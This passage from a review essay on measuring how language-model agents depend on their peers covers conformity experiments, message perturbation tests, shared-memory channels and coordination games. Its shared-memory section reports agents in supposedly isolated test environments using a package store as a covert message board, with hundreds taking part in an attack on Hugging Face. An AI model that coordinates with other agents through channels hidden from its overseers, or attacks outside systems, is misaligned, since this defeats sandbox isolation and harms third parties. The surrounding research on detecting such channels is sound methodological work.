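| Qwen2.5-7B, unanswerable | 99.9% | 97.9% | 91.4% | 78.1% | 61.2% | 30.4% |
| GPT-4o, unanswerable | 97.4% | 97.8% | 96.3% | 82.7% | 38.3% | 16.7% |

Qwen2.5-14B shows masking on unanswerable questions. Changing one peer made no difference to its accuracy, while changing all five almost eliminated its correct answers. Ko and colleagues describe accuracy as collapsing once the wrong peers form a majority of three. But here accuracy fell only 5 points with the third wrong peer and 37 with the fourth, so the collapse seems to require more than a bare majority. On answerable questions, the model's accuracy fell 16 points with the second wrong peer and 25 with the third. The shape of the curve evidently depends on the task as well as the model.

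The smaller Qwen2.5-7B declined more steadily. This might suggest that it follows the average of its peers, but the decline could well be a mixture of sharp changes at different points for different questions. The representative ran at a temperature of zero, a setting meant to make it always pick its most likely words, so for a given prompt it either gave the right answer or didn't. The probabilities the model gave to possible answers would help settle this.

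On harder questions, more peers are wrong than the horizontal axis shows. Qwen2.5-14B answered only 42% of the science and engineering questions correctly on its own, and its honest peers were copies of it, so many of them were presumably wrong already. Replacing a peer that is already wrong may change very little. A better axis would count only the peers whose answers changed.

The response also depends on which model writes the false messages. On yes-or-no questions about whether a request needed an external tool, three wrong peers reduced Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy to 8.75% when they were copies of the same model. Accuracy was 39.0% when the smaller Qwen2.5-7B wrote the wrong arguments. The sharp drop also occurred in a receiver that reasons before it answers. When GPT-4o wrote the wrong arguments, OpenAI's o4-mini was right on 98.6% of unanswerable questions about race with two wrong peers,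 but on only 66.8% with three.

### Majorities with a history

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) also kept the number of peers fixed, at six, but gave them a track record. The receiver sees the peers answer five questions before the scored one. In the *Trust* condition, the peers are right on the earlier questions and wrong on the last, and the *Doubt* condition reverses this. The "conformity rate" is the share of questions the receiver gets right alone but wrong in the given condition.

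To shrink the majority, the researchers reversed the behaviour of the last few peers in the list. As the majority in the Doubt condition went from six to three, Llama3-70B's conformity rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6%. GPT-4o's fell from 26.6% to 11.5%, and in the Trust condition from 37.9% to 17.3%. Other models moved the other way at first. When a single peer broke from the majority, Qwen2-72B's rate rose from 30.0% to 39.9%, and Llama3.1-405B's rate in the Trust condition rose from 15.3% to 29.7%. (The paper attributes Qwen's figures to Trust, but its tables give 30.0% for Doubt and 30.5% for Trust.)

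"Conformity" is a misleading name for the Doubt results. The peers' last answer is correct in that condition, so a model that switches to a wrong answer is not following it. The model may be discounting that answer because of the peers' record, or it may be imitating their earlier mistakes. "Majority" is also the wrong word for three out of six, which is a tie.

Weng and colleagues suggest that one dissenting voice may have made Qwen2-72B more conformist. If the figures come from the Doubt condition, another explanation is possible. The dissenter in that condition answered all the earlier questions correctly and the last one incorrectly. A model that had worked out which peers were reliable would have good reason to accept that peer's wrong answer, and the study would count this as conformity. Each dissenter changes both the peers' record on the earlier questions and their answers to the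 last one, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The researchers also ran a version with no earlier questions, in which they chose the members of the majority at random. In this version, the size of the majority hardly affected Llama3-70B but strongly affected Qwen2-72B. Random selection and the lack of earlier questions may each explain part of the difference from the earlier result. The size of the majority also had less room to affect Llama3-70B, which gave up only 14.7% of its correct answers even with six wrong peers and no earlier questions, compared with 28.9% for Qwen2-72B.

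### One dissenter

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people often repeated an obviously wrong answer when everyone before them had given it. They did so in about 32% of trials, but in only 5.5% when one other person gave the right answer. Language models don't respond consistently to such an ally. When one of five peers was honest, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on Ko and colleagues' unanswerable questions rose from 7.4% to 56.5%, which resembles the human result. On answerable questions, it rose only from 19.7% to 27.3%.

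*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) found that the effect depends on who the ally is. The researchers gave 12 language models the wrong answers of seven peers and labelled the peers as members of the model's own group or another one. The groups were AI systems and humans, different model families, or simply "Group Blue" and "Group Green". Without group labels, the models adopted the wrong answer in 13.3% of cases. The table shows the rates with labels, averaged over the three kinds of group.

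| Wrong majority | No ally | Correct ally from the model's own group | Correct ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

An ally from the same group as the majority made almost no difference. When the majority belonged to the models' own group, a correct ally from the other group made the models more likely to answer wrongly, perhaps because the ally drew attention to the division between the groups. Asking the models to reason first lowered the rate without labels to 6.7% and removed most of these effects, though an ally from the models' own group still helped against a majority from the other group.

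Soffer and colleagues cite earlier studies whose results also conflict. In one, a small fraction of correct peers reduced conformity on visual tasks. In another, a single correct ally increased conformity for most models on multiple-choice questions. The response to one changed peer therefore doesn't depend on number alone. If the peers have different labels, a tester should plot a separate curve for each label instead of pooling the results.

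### Adding peers who all agree

In October 2026, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*. Each model first filled in the blank in ten sentences, 100 times per sentence. It then chose between words in multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after reading that one, two, five or ten other participants had all chosen the word it had picked less often. The researchers asked each question 100 times for each number of participants, so they could measure a change in probability on a single question.

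When a model had often written both words on its own, one participant raised its use of the less common one by 22 percentage points on average, and ten raised it by 49. Almost all of the growth came before the fifth participant, and the average changed by less than 3 points between five and ten. When the participants chose a word with a very different meaning from the word the model used most, the effect stayed near zero regardless of how many participants there were.

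The growth from 22 to 49 points suggests that the models take the number of peers into account. If they had moved a fixed part of the way towards their peers' average, one peer would have had as much effect as ten. A receiver that gives its own view the same weight as each peer's, for instance, gives n peers a combined weight of n/(n + 1). This weight also levels off, from 50% for one peer to 83% for five and 91% for ten.

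Part of the plateau is a ceiling effect. On one question, GPT-6 Sol chose "isolation" in 41% of trials when alone and in 100% after five participants had chosen it, so another five could not raise the share. Measuring the response in log-odds would avoid some of this compression, but a share of exactly 100% would still require more trials or direct access to the probabilities.

Some curves fall as more peers are perturbed, which a ceiling can't explain. When alone, GPT-6 Sol always chose "dread" over "anxiety" in a sentence about a student facing trigonometry problems. It switched to "anxiety" in 22% of trials after one participant chose that word, in 66% after two and 96% after five, but in only 68% after ten. With 100 trials for each number of participants, the 28-point drop is far too large to be chance. Perhaps ten identical answers looked contrived, but the experiment doesn't test that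 explanation. On one question, a model moved away from its peers. It chose "deserted" over "empty" in 43% of trials when alone, but in only 2% after five participants had chosen "deserted".

Shehata and Li also increased the number of peers, up to five. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98% to 9% with two peers and was 8% with five. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, showed no tendency to follow the group at any number of peers. This shows only that the model resisted wrong answers. A model that can solve these tasks itself might ignore a wrong consensus on them but still accept a right one on tasks it can't solve.

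The researchers propose that accuracy decays exponentially with the total pressure from peers:

accuracy = accuracy with no peers × e^(−cL).

L is the sum of the peers' individual pressures, and c is larger for hard tasks and for models that are easy to sway. If all peers exerted equal pressure, the formula wouldn't fit the GPT-5.4 results. Even if the drop was spread evenly over the first two peers, each would leave about 30% of the previous accuracy, and five would leave 0.25% instead of 8%. The formula allows a different weight for each position, so it can fit the data if later peers count for less. But with enough free weights it could fit almost any falling curve, so a good fit alone would be little evidence of how the model combines its peers' influence.

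### Shares and numbers in large populations

When a group always has five peers, a response to the number of changed peers is easily confused with a response to their share. Varying the size of the group separates the two. *WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) varies it from 100 to 2,000 agents in a simulated financial market, where the agents exchange messages and trade for 30 days. Some agents are harmful, and in the main scenario they promote an asset in a "pump-and-dump" scheme. The market counts as "collapsed" if harmful information spreads widely and prices or trading conditions are severely disrupted.

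With 100 agents, collapse became as likely as not when about five (4.7%) were harmful. With 2,000 agents, it took about 44 (2.2%), which is more than the five expected if only the number of harmful agents mattered and fewer than the 94 expected if only their share mattered. Over the whole range of market sizes, this critical share fell roughly in proportion to N^(−0.22), where N is the total number of agents. A fixed number of harmful agents also did less damage in a larger market.

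This curve describes an outcome effect for a whole system, and it can't show how any single agent responds to its peers. Making the agents more responsive to social information hardly changed the point of collapse, but letting messages reach more agents did change it. The collapse rate rose steeply with the share of harmful agents, but this could happen without any individual agent having a threshold. A market counts as collapsed when its scores pass fixed cut-offs. If the damage grows steadily with that share and runs of the simulation differ little, nearly all runs will pass the cut-offs at about the same share.

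### Why each neighbour matters less in a bigger group

Agents that move often adjust to the average of their neighbours, and the effect of one neighbour then shrinks as the group grows. Mateo, Kuan and Bouffanais (2015), in *Excess of Social Behavior Reduces the Capacity to Respond to Perturbations*, studied this with a standard model of how a group reaches consensus. Each agent has a state x, such as its direction of travel, which changes at the rate

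dx/dt = (r/N) × Σⱼ (xⱼ − x).

An agent responds to N neighbours, and r is how quickly it reacts. If all the neighbours agree with the agent and the state of one suddenly changes by 1, the agent starts to follow at a rate of r/N, which is 0.25r with four neighbours and 0.05r with twenty. If all the neighbours change by 1, the rate is r regardless of how many there are. The response is again linear, in proportion to the share of neighbours that changed.

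More neighbours can still help the group as a whole, because a change reaches everyone in fewer steps. Mateo and colleagues simulated 2,048 agents following a leader that swung back and forth. When the leader moved slowly, extra links always improved the group's ability to follow. When the leader moved fast, extra links reduced that ability, because the leader reversed before its neighbours had moved far. In that case, each of the leader's N neighbours moves by an amount proportional to 1/N. The group's response, measured as the sum of the squares of these movements, is therefore proportional to N × (1/N)², or 1/N, so doubling the number of links halves the response to a fast change.

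In another simulation, a predator hunted a swarm whose members aligned with their neighbours. The time between catches was longest when each member aligned with about 20 neighbours, roughly 40% longer than when the members ignored each other. This advantage disappeared with many more neighbours.

The paper also reports simulations of threshold agents, which switched state only when more than half of their neighbours had switched. Such an agent switches only after at least three of four neighbours, six of ten or eleven of twenty have done so. Changing only one neighbour would produce no response in any of these cases.

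Tests that displace one teammate at a time give results that are not directly comparable between teams of different sizes. If a predator steers by the average position of its teammates, displacing one of two teammates shifts that average five times as far as displacing one of ten. The predator in the larger team would seem much less dependent, even though it relies on its teammates as a whole just as much. Displacing the same share of teammates in both teams, all in the same direction, makes the comparison fair.

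A trained predator may react only to its nearest teammate rather than to the average of all of them. In that case, adding distant teammates won't weaken the reaction, and displacing a randomly chosen teammate will usually have no effect. Starlings respond to about six or seven others, however large the flock is. If a starling weighs those neighbours equally, each has about a seventh of the influence on it.

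## What changes when the agents have no bodies

Changing a teammate's position and rewriting a peer's message are both perturbations, but the position test that Zaroukian and colleagues describe relies on several properties of positions that text lacks.

| What the test takes for granted | A teammate's position | A peer's text |
|---|---|---|
| A change has a size in known units | An offset of 0.3 is twice an offset of 0.15 | There is no agreed unit |
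| A small change has a small meaning | Nearly equal positions usually call for nearly equal actions | One word can reverse the meaning |
| The tester can recognize impossible inputs | A position outside the arena is invalid | A message can contradict something elsewhere in the prompt |
| The peer's signal has a known place in the input | The same two numbers hold it at every step | Quotations and summaries can spread it through the prompt |
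| The response is a movement | The network's output is an acceleration | The output may be an answer, an argument, a command or an edited file |

### How large is a change of one word?

Suppose a delivery agent can take a bridge or a slower ferry, and a peer sends it the message "the bridge is open". The *edit distance* between two texts is the smallest number of added, removed or replaced words that turns one into the other.

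| Altered message | Edit distance | What it means to a driver |
|---|---|---|
| "that bridge is open" | 1 | The same |
| "the bridge is closed" | 1 | The opposite |
| "you can drive across" | 4 | The same |
| No message | 4 | Nothing either way |

Replacing one word of the message "the bridge is open" can reverse its meaning, while replacing all four can leave its meaning intact. Deletion also changes all four words, but its effect depends on what the receiving agent assumes when it gets no message. If the agent assumes bridges are open unless told otherwise, deleting the message won't change what it does. A tester who tried only deletion would conclude that the agent ignores its peer, even though it would have switched to the ferry if told "the bridge is closed".

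The meaning of a message also depends on the reader. A drawbridge is open to boats when it is raised, so "the bridge is open" can mean that cars cannot cross. "You can drive across" then means the opposite of the original, although it would be a paraphrase if the bridge were open to cars. A measure that compares only the two texts cannot detect this difference, because the texts are the same in both cases.

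One substitute for edit distance is a *judged score*, in which people or another language model rate how much the meaning has changed, as a model rated the answers in Liu and colleagues' study of values. A judge can consider the receiver's situation, so it could handle the drawbridge example. But a judge rating meaning may miss a change in tone that also affects the receiver. If the judge is a copy of the receiver, both may misread a message in the same way. People should at least check a sample of the ratings.

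*Embedding distance* takes less computation. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a network computes from a text, and texts that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar lists. Opposites can therefore get similar lists too, because people write "open" and "closed" in much the same sentences. "The bridge is closed" may well be nearer to the original than "you can drive across". Embedding distance is better suited to checking that a replacement stays on the same subject.

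The change in an answer's probability has a unit and depends on the situation, as it should. Suppose the agent chooses the bridge with a probability of 95% after the original message, 94% after the paraphrase, 80% with no message and 5% after "the bridge is closed". Relative to the original message, the paraphrase changes the log-odds of choosing the bridge by 0.19, deletion by 1.56 and the reversal by 5.89.

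However, these numbers measure the receiver's response, not the size of the perturbation. If a tester calls a change large because the receiver reacts strongly to it, the claim that the receiver reacts strongly to large changes becomes true by definition. Every change would also count as small for a receiver that ignores its peers. The tester therefore needs a measure of size that doesn't depend on the receiver. In tasks like Chu and Shen's, where all the probabilities are known, Bayes' rule gives the shift that a message should cause. Elsewhere, the tester could average the shifts of several other models that have the same information. If those models shift by an average of 5.9 and the receiver by 2.9, the receiver reacts about half as much as they do, though its reaction may still be the right one.

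Often the tester doesn't need a scale and can write just two altered versions of each message. One is a paraphrase, and the other reverses the meaning with as few edits as possible. The receiver's response to the paraphrase shows how much the wording matters, and any further response to the reversal comes from the content. Two versions can't produce a smooth profile of response against displacement, but they do show whether the receiver uses what its peer tells it. Someone still has to confirm that each paraphrase means the same thing as the original to this particular receiver.

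### Contradictions, copies and free-form answers

A short piece of code can check whether a replacement position lies inside the arena, but a replacement message is harder to check. An ordinary message such as "The bridge is closed" may conflict with a traffic report 3,000 words earlier in the same prompt. The receiver may then distrust the peer or recheck everything, and the tester will measure its reaction to the contradiction. A language model can search the prompt for conflicts, though it will miss some. Drawing the replacement from the peer itself, as Chen and colleagues do, lowers the risk of a conflict.

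The signal is also hard to isolate after the first exchange, because the receiver may repeat it in its own answers. By the third round of a discussion, the receiver may already have written, "Since the bridge is open, I'll drive." If the tester changes only the peer's original message, the receiver can still follow its own copy, and the test will underestimate the dependence. Changing the copy too would alter the receiver's words, which the test should hold fixed. The cleanest solution is to change the message when it first arrives and measure the receiver's next output, before any copies exist. To study later rounds, the tester has to let the receiver write new answers after the change, which measures an outcome effect.

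It is also hard to measure how much two outputs differ. Two delivery plans may differ in every sentence and still use the same route. If the agent ends by choosing among fixed options, the tester can make a clear comparison using the probability it gives each option. But adding such a choice for the test may alter the answer, so for agents that do real work it is often better to compare a concrete act, such as whether the agent booked the ferry.

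### Channels that nobody set up

Agents that share files, a cache or a memory service can use each other's work without sending messages, so a tester may have no message to perturb. Biologists call coordination through traces in a shared medium *stigmergy*. Agents with bodies can do this too. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* points out that each can react to changes the other makes in the environment while their moves look unrelated.

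*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which agents in OpenAI test environments that were supposed to be isolated from one another turned a shared store of software packages into a message board. METR, an evaluation organisation, investigated and counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

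The researchers built a small experiment around the same mechanism. Four copies of a model each received a short arithmetic problem, and two of the problems were halves of one calculation. In one run, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298 and another the digits of 659838. The answer to both problems was the product of the two sums, 34 × 39 = 1,326, but neither agent had the other's number. The other two agents had problems they could solve alone. Each agent could list, read and write entries in a store that the prompt described as part of its own workspace. All four agents shared the same store, and no prompt mentioned other agents.

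The study covered nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol. In the original version, agents running GPT-6 Astra read one another's entries in all 50 runs, Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so in 2 of 50, and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents did so in none of 100.

In early November 2026, the researchers removed the clause "check your workspace again before submitting" from the prompt. In a separate condition, they kept the clause but gave each agent a private store that looked identical. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's results over 50 runs per condition, with the original version first and the rebuilt version second.

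| Condition | Runs in which an agent read another's entry | Runs in which both halves of the pair answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Shared store, with the clause | 50 and 50 | 49 and 47 |
| Shared store, without the clause | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Private store, with the clause | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The step-by-step records explain the drop. All the paired agents looked at the store in their first step, when it was still empty. With the clause, almost all of them looked again after their partner had written its result, and every agent that did found and read the result. Without the clause, none listed the entries again after their partner had written. The agents also wrote less, with at least one of the pair saving a result in only 28 and 23 of the 50 runs, compared with all 50 before.

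The private store provides the evidence of dependence, because it removes the other agents' entries without changing the prompts or the interface. Counting reads would not be enough, because an agent can read an entry without relying on it. In one run, an agent working on a number sequence read the value 77, which another agent had saved under the same name. It noted that 77 was wrong for its own problem and submitted the correct answer, 52.

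A tester who looked only for messages between these agents would have found none and might have called the agents independent. A tester who knew about the store but used the shorter prompt would have concluded that GPT-6 Astra almost never uses other agents' work. Adding one ordinary sentence that doesn't read as an invitation to collaborate makes the same model use their work every time. A finding of no dependence therefore applies only to the channels and the exact prompt tested.

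An apparent lack of dependence may also mean that there was nothing to depend on. The paired Gemini 3.7 Flash agents never saved a result in 100 runs of the original version, so their partners had nothing to find. When the researchers put the two partial results into the store beforehand, both agents answered correctly in all 50 runs of each version. Before reporting that a receiver ignores its peers, a tester should plant a useful signal in the channel and confirm that the receiver doesn't notice it or doesn't use it. Planting a false value would be even more informative. For example, if the stored sum were 40 instead of 39, an agent that relied on it would answer 1,360.

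The exact rates may not hold for other systems. The original problems named the two missing quantities, which gave the agents ready-made labels for their entries. When the second researcher wrote new problems and prompts, GPT-6 Astra agents read each other's entries in 41 of 50 runs, and both agents in the pair answered correctly in only 13. The model also ran with a lower reasoning setting in that version, so the wording may not be the only cause of the difference.

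For a working system, the tester can list every place where one agent can write and another can read, give each agent a private copy of all of them, and compare the results. This catches channels the designers overlooked, but not any that the tester left off the list.

### Agreement without contact

Copies of one model may give the same answers even with every channel closed, because their shared training is a common cause. Lowe and colleagues mention that agents that learn by trial and error may similarly coordinate through a learned convention, without needing to communicate.

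The amount of agreement to expect is easy to calculate for a single question. If a model gives answer a with probability pₐ, two isolated copies agree with probability

Σₐ pₐ².

A model that answers A in 80% of runs and B in 20% will agree with an isolated copy of itself 68% of the time (0.64 + 0.04). Three isolated copies will all agree 52% of the time. A tester who sees three agents agree on such a question therefore learns almost nothing about whether they influence each other.

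*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on small cooperative games and found that copies often fail to agree on arbitrary matters, even though they reason in the same way. In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can turn on a light that Bob sees, which loses no points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal. Either player can also end the game for a small reward. The light is useful only if both players connect it with the same animal, and they cannot agree on this beforehand.

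Gemini 3 Pro always used the light to mean "cat", so two copies of it coordinated well. When Qwen3-Max-Thinking played Alice, it turned the light on no matter which animal it saw. When it played Bob, it guessed "cat" if the light was on and "dog" if it was off, so two copies would be right only half the time. Bob's guess depends completely on a light that carries no information. This is positive listening without positive signalling, the reverse of what Lowe and colleagues found in their trained agents.

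The models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of games without this information and in about 5% with it. In the remaining games where it had the information, it turned the light on regardless of the animal. It apparently relied on its copy to share a convention that it didn't have itself.

In another game, one player chooses a row of a table while the other chooses a column, without any signal between them, and they earn the reward in the cell they selected. Copies of GPT-5.2 earned nothing in 22% of 100 games, and copies of Grok 4.1 Fast in 34%. Adding general advice that warned against arbitrary conventions to both players' prompts cut these failures to 16% and 3%, respectively. A shared instruction can therefore sharply increase agreement between agents that have no influence on each other.

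Most of these models date from late 2025, and the results for newer ones are mixed. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 5 removes the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removes it far less often than GPT-5.2 did. The games also involve arbitrary choices, whereas copies that answer factual questions share much of their knowledge and many of the same mistakes. The tester therefore can't assume that copies will agree or that they won't, and has to run isolated copies on the same task with the same prompt and count how often they agree.

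### When success is evidence enough

Text also makes some things easier, since the tester can restore a language model's input exactly and, with suitable software, replay its output. Lowe and colleagues argue that a perturbation test is unnecessary in some settings. They distinguish *situated* environments, where agents can act on the world or on each other, from *non-situated* ones, where they only send and receive signals. The usual non-situated example is a referential game, in which a speaker sees which of several pictures is the target and sends a message, and a listener uses the message to pick a picture. If the pair's success rate rises, either the speaker's messages or the listener's understanding of them has probably improved, because little else could. In a situated task such as the chase, one team may earn more than another only because its members steer better.

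A debate between language models looks non-situated because the models only exchange text. But high accuracy after a debate doesn't show that they communicated. In Batra and colleagues' experiment, debate made the Qwen agents' vote only about one percentage point more accurate, so nearly all of the final accuracy came from what the models could do alone.

The argument works for referential games, where the listener can't see the target, but not for debates, where every model has the whole question. Whether agents have bodies therefore matters less than whether the receiver lacks something that only a peer can supply. The shared-memory experiment meets this condition, even though its agents could act on a common store. When the researchers removed the store, GPT-5 Nano pairs succeeded in 0 of 49 runs, down from 15 of 49. Across both versions of the main study, the agents read no one else's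 entry in 1,214 runs, and in none of those were both agents correct. Guessing would rarely succeed, since both would have to be right and even the most common digit sum of a six-digit number occurs only about 6% of the time.

A simple preliminary test is to run the receiver on the task without access to its peers. If it does no better than chance, success with peers is good evidence that information reached it, but doesn't identify the route, which could be an undisclosed channel. If it already does well alone, only changing the peers' signals will show whether it uses them.

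### Language models that move

Some agents have both a body and a language model. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated human and a robot that do household jobs together, such as moving plates from the dining table to the kitchen. A separate copy of the same language model plans for each of them. They can't send messages, but the researchers could switch two sources of information about the partner on or off. One is the partner's visible state, such as "Walking in hallway_1". The other is object knowledge, which updates each agent's record of where things are with what its partner knows. Both work only while the agents are in the same room.

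The researchers ran every combination on 1,000 tasks with four models. The table shows the results for the weakest and the strongest.

| Information about the partner | Llama-3.1-8B: tasks completed | Llama-3.1-8B: time steps | DeepSeek V3.2: tasks completed | DeepSeek V3.2: time steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60.9% | 4,214 | 82.3% | 3,857 |
| Visible state | 58.8% | 4,022 | 83.6% | 3,112 |
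| Object knowledge | 54.3% | 4,914 | 82.2% | 2,951 |
| Both | 62.3% | 3,781 | 82.4% | 2,794 |

For DeepSeek, the pair finished in 28% fewer steps when given both kinds of information. Seeing the partner's state also cut unnecessary rearrangements of objects from 38.2% of actions to 28.1%. The completion rate barely changed, so a tester who looked only at that would have missed the effect. For the Llama model, object knowledge alone caused a drop of 6.6 percentage points, about three times the standard error, although each condition ran only once.

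Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that the Llama model couldn't tell why its records had changed. The updates carry no label, so when a cup's recorded position changes, the agent can't know whether its partner moved the cup or only saw it. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but they could by adding the label and changing nothing else.

The researchers also had the models predict their partner's next action before choosing their own. This lowered the completion rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, even though the share of planning steps in which the models mentioned their partner rose from 10–53% to 55–100%. An agent can therefore mention its partner often without making good use of what it knows about that partner.

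This setting restores some of the convenience of position tests. The partner's state appears in a recognizable line with a fixed format, and the robot responds with one of 9 types of action, the human with one of 14. Unlabelled object knowledge is more like the shared store, because the receiver's input doesn't show which parts came from a peer.

The experiment switched whole sources of information on and off, which has the usual drawbacks of deletion: the prompts changed in length, and the visible-state condition also gave each agent whatever its partner could currently see. The results measure effects on the outcomes of entire tasks, and the DeepSeek and Gemini models ran on outside services that may not repeat an output exactly. A one-step test would avoid most of these problems. With one of the Llama models, which ran locally, a tester could stop at a recorded planning step, change the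 partner's action from "Walking in hallway_1" to "Picking apple_0", and compare the probability that the robot goes for the same apple before and after the change. The simulator could check that the apple is within the partner's reach, restoring the filter for impossible inputs.
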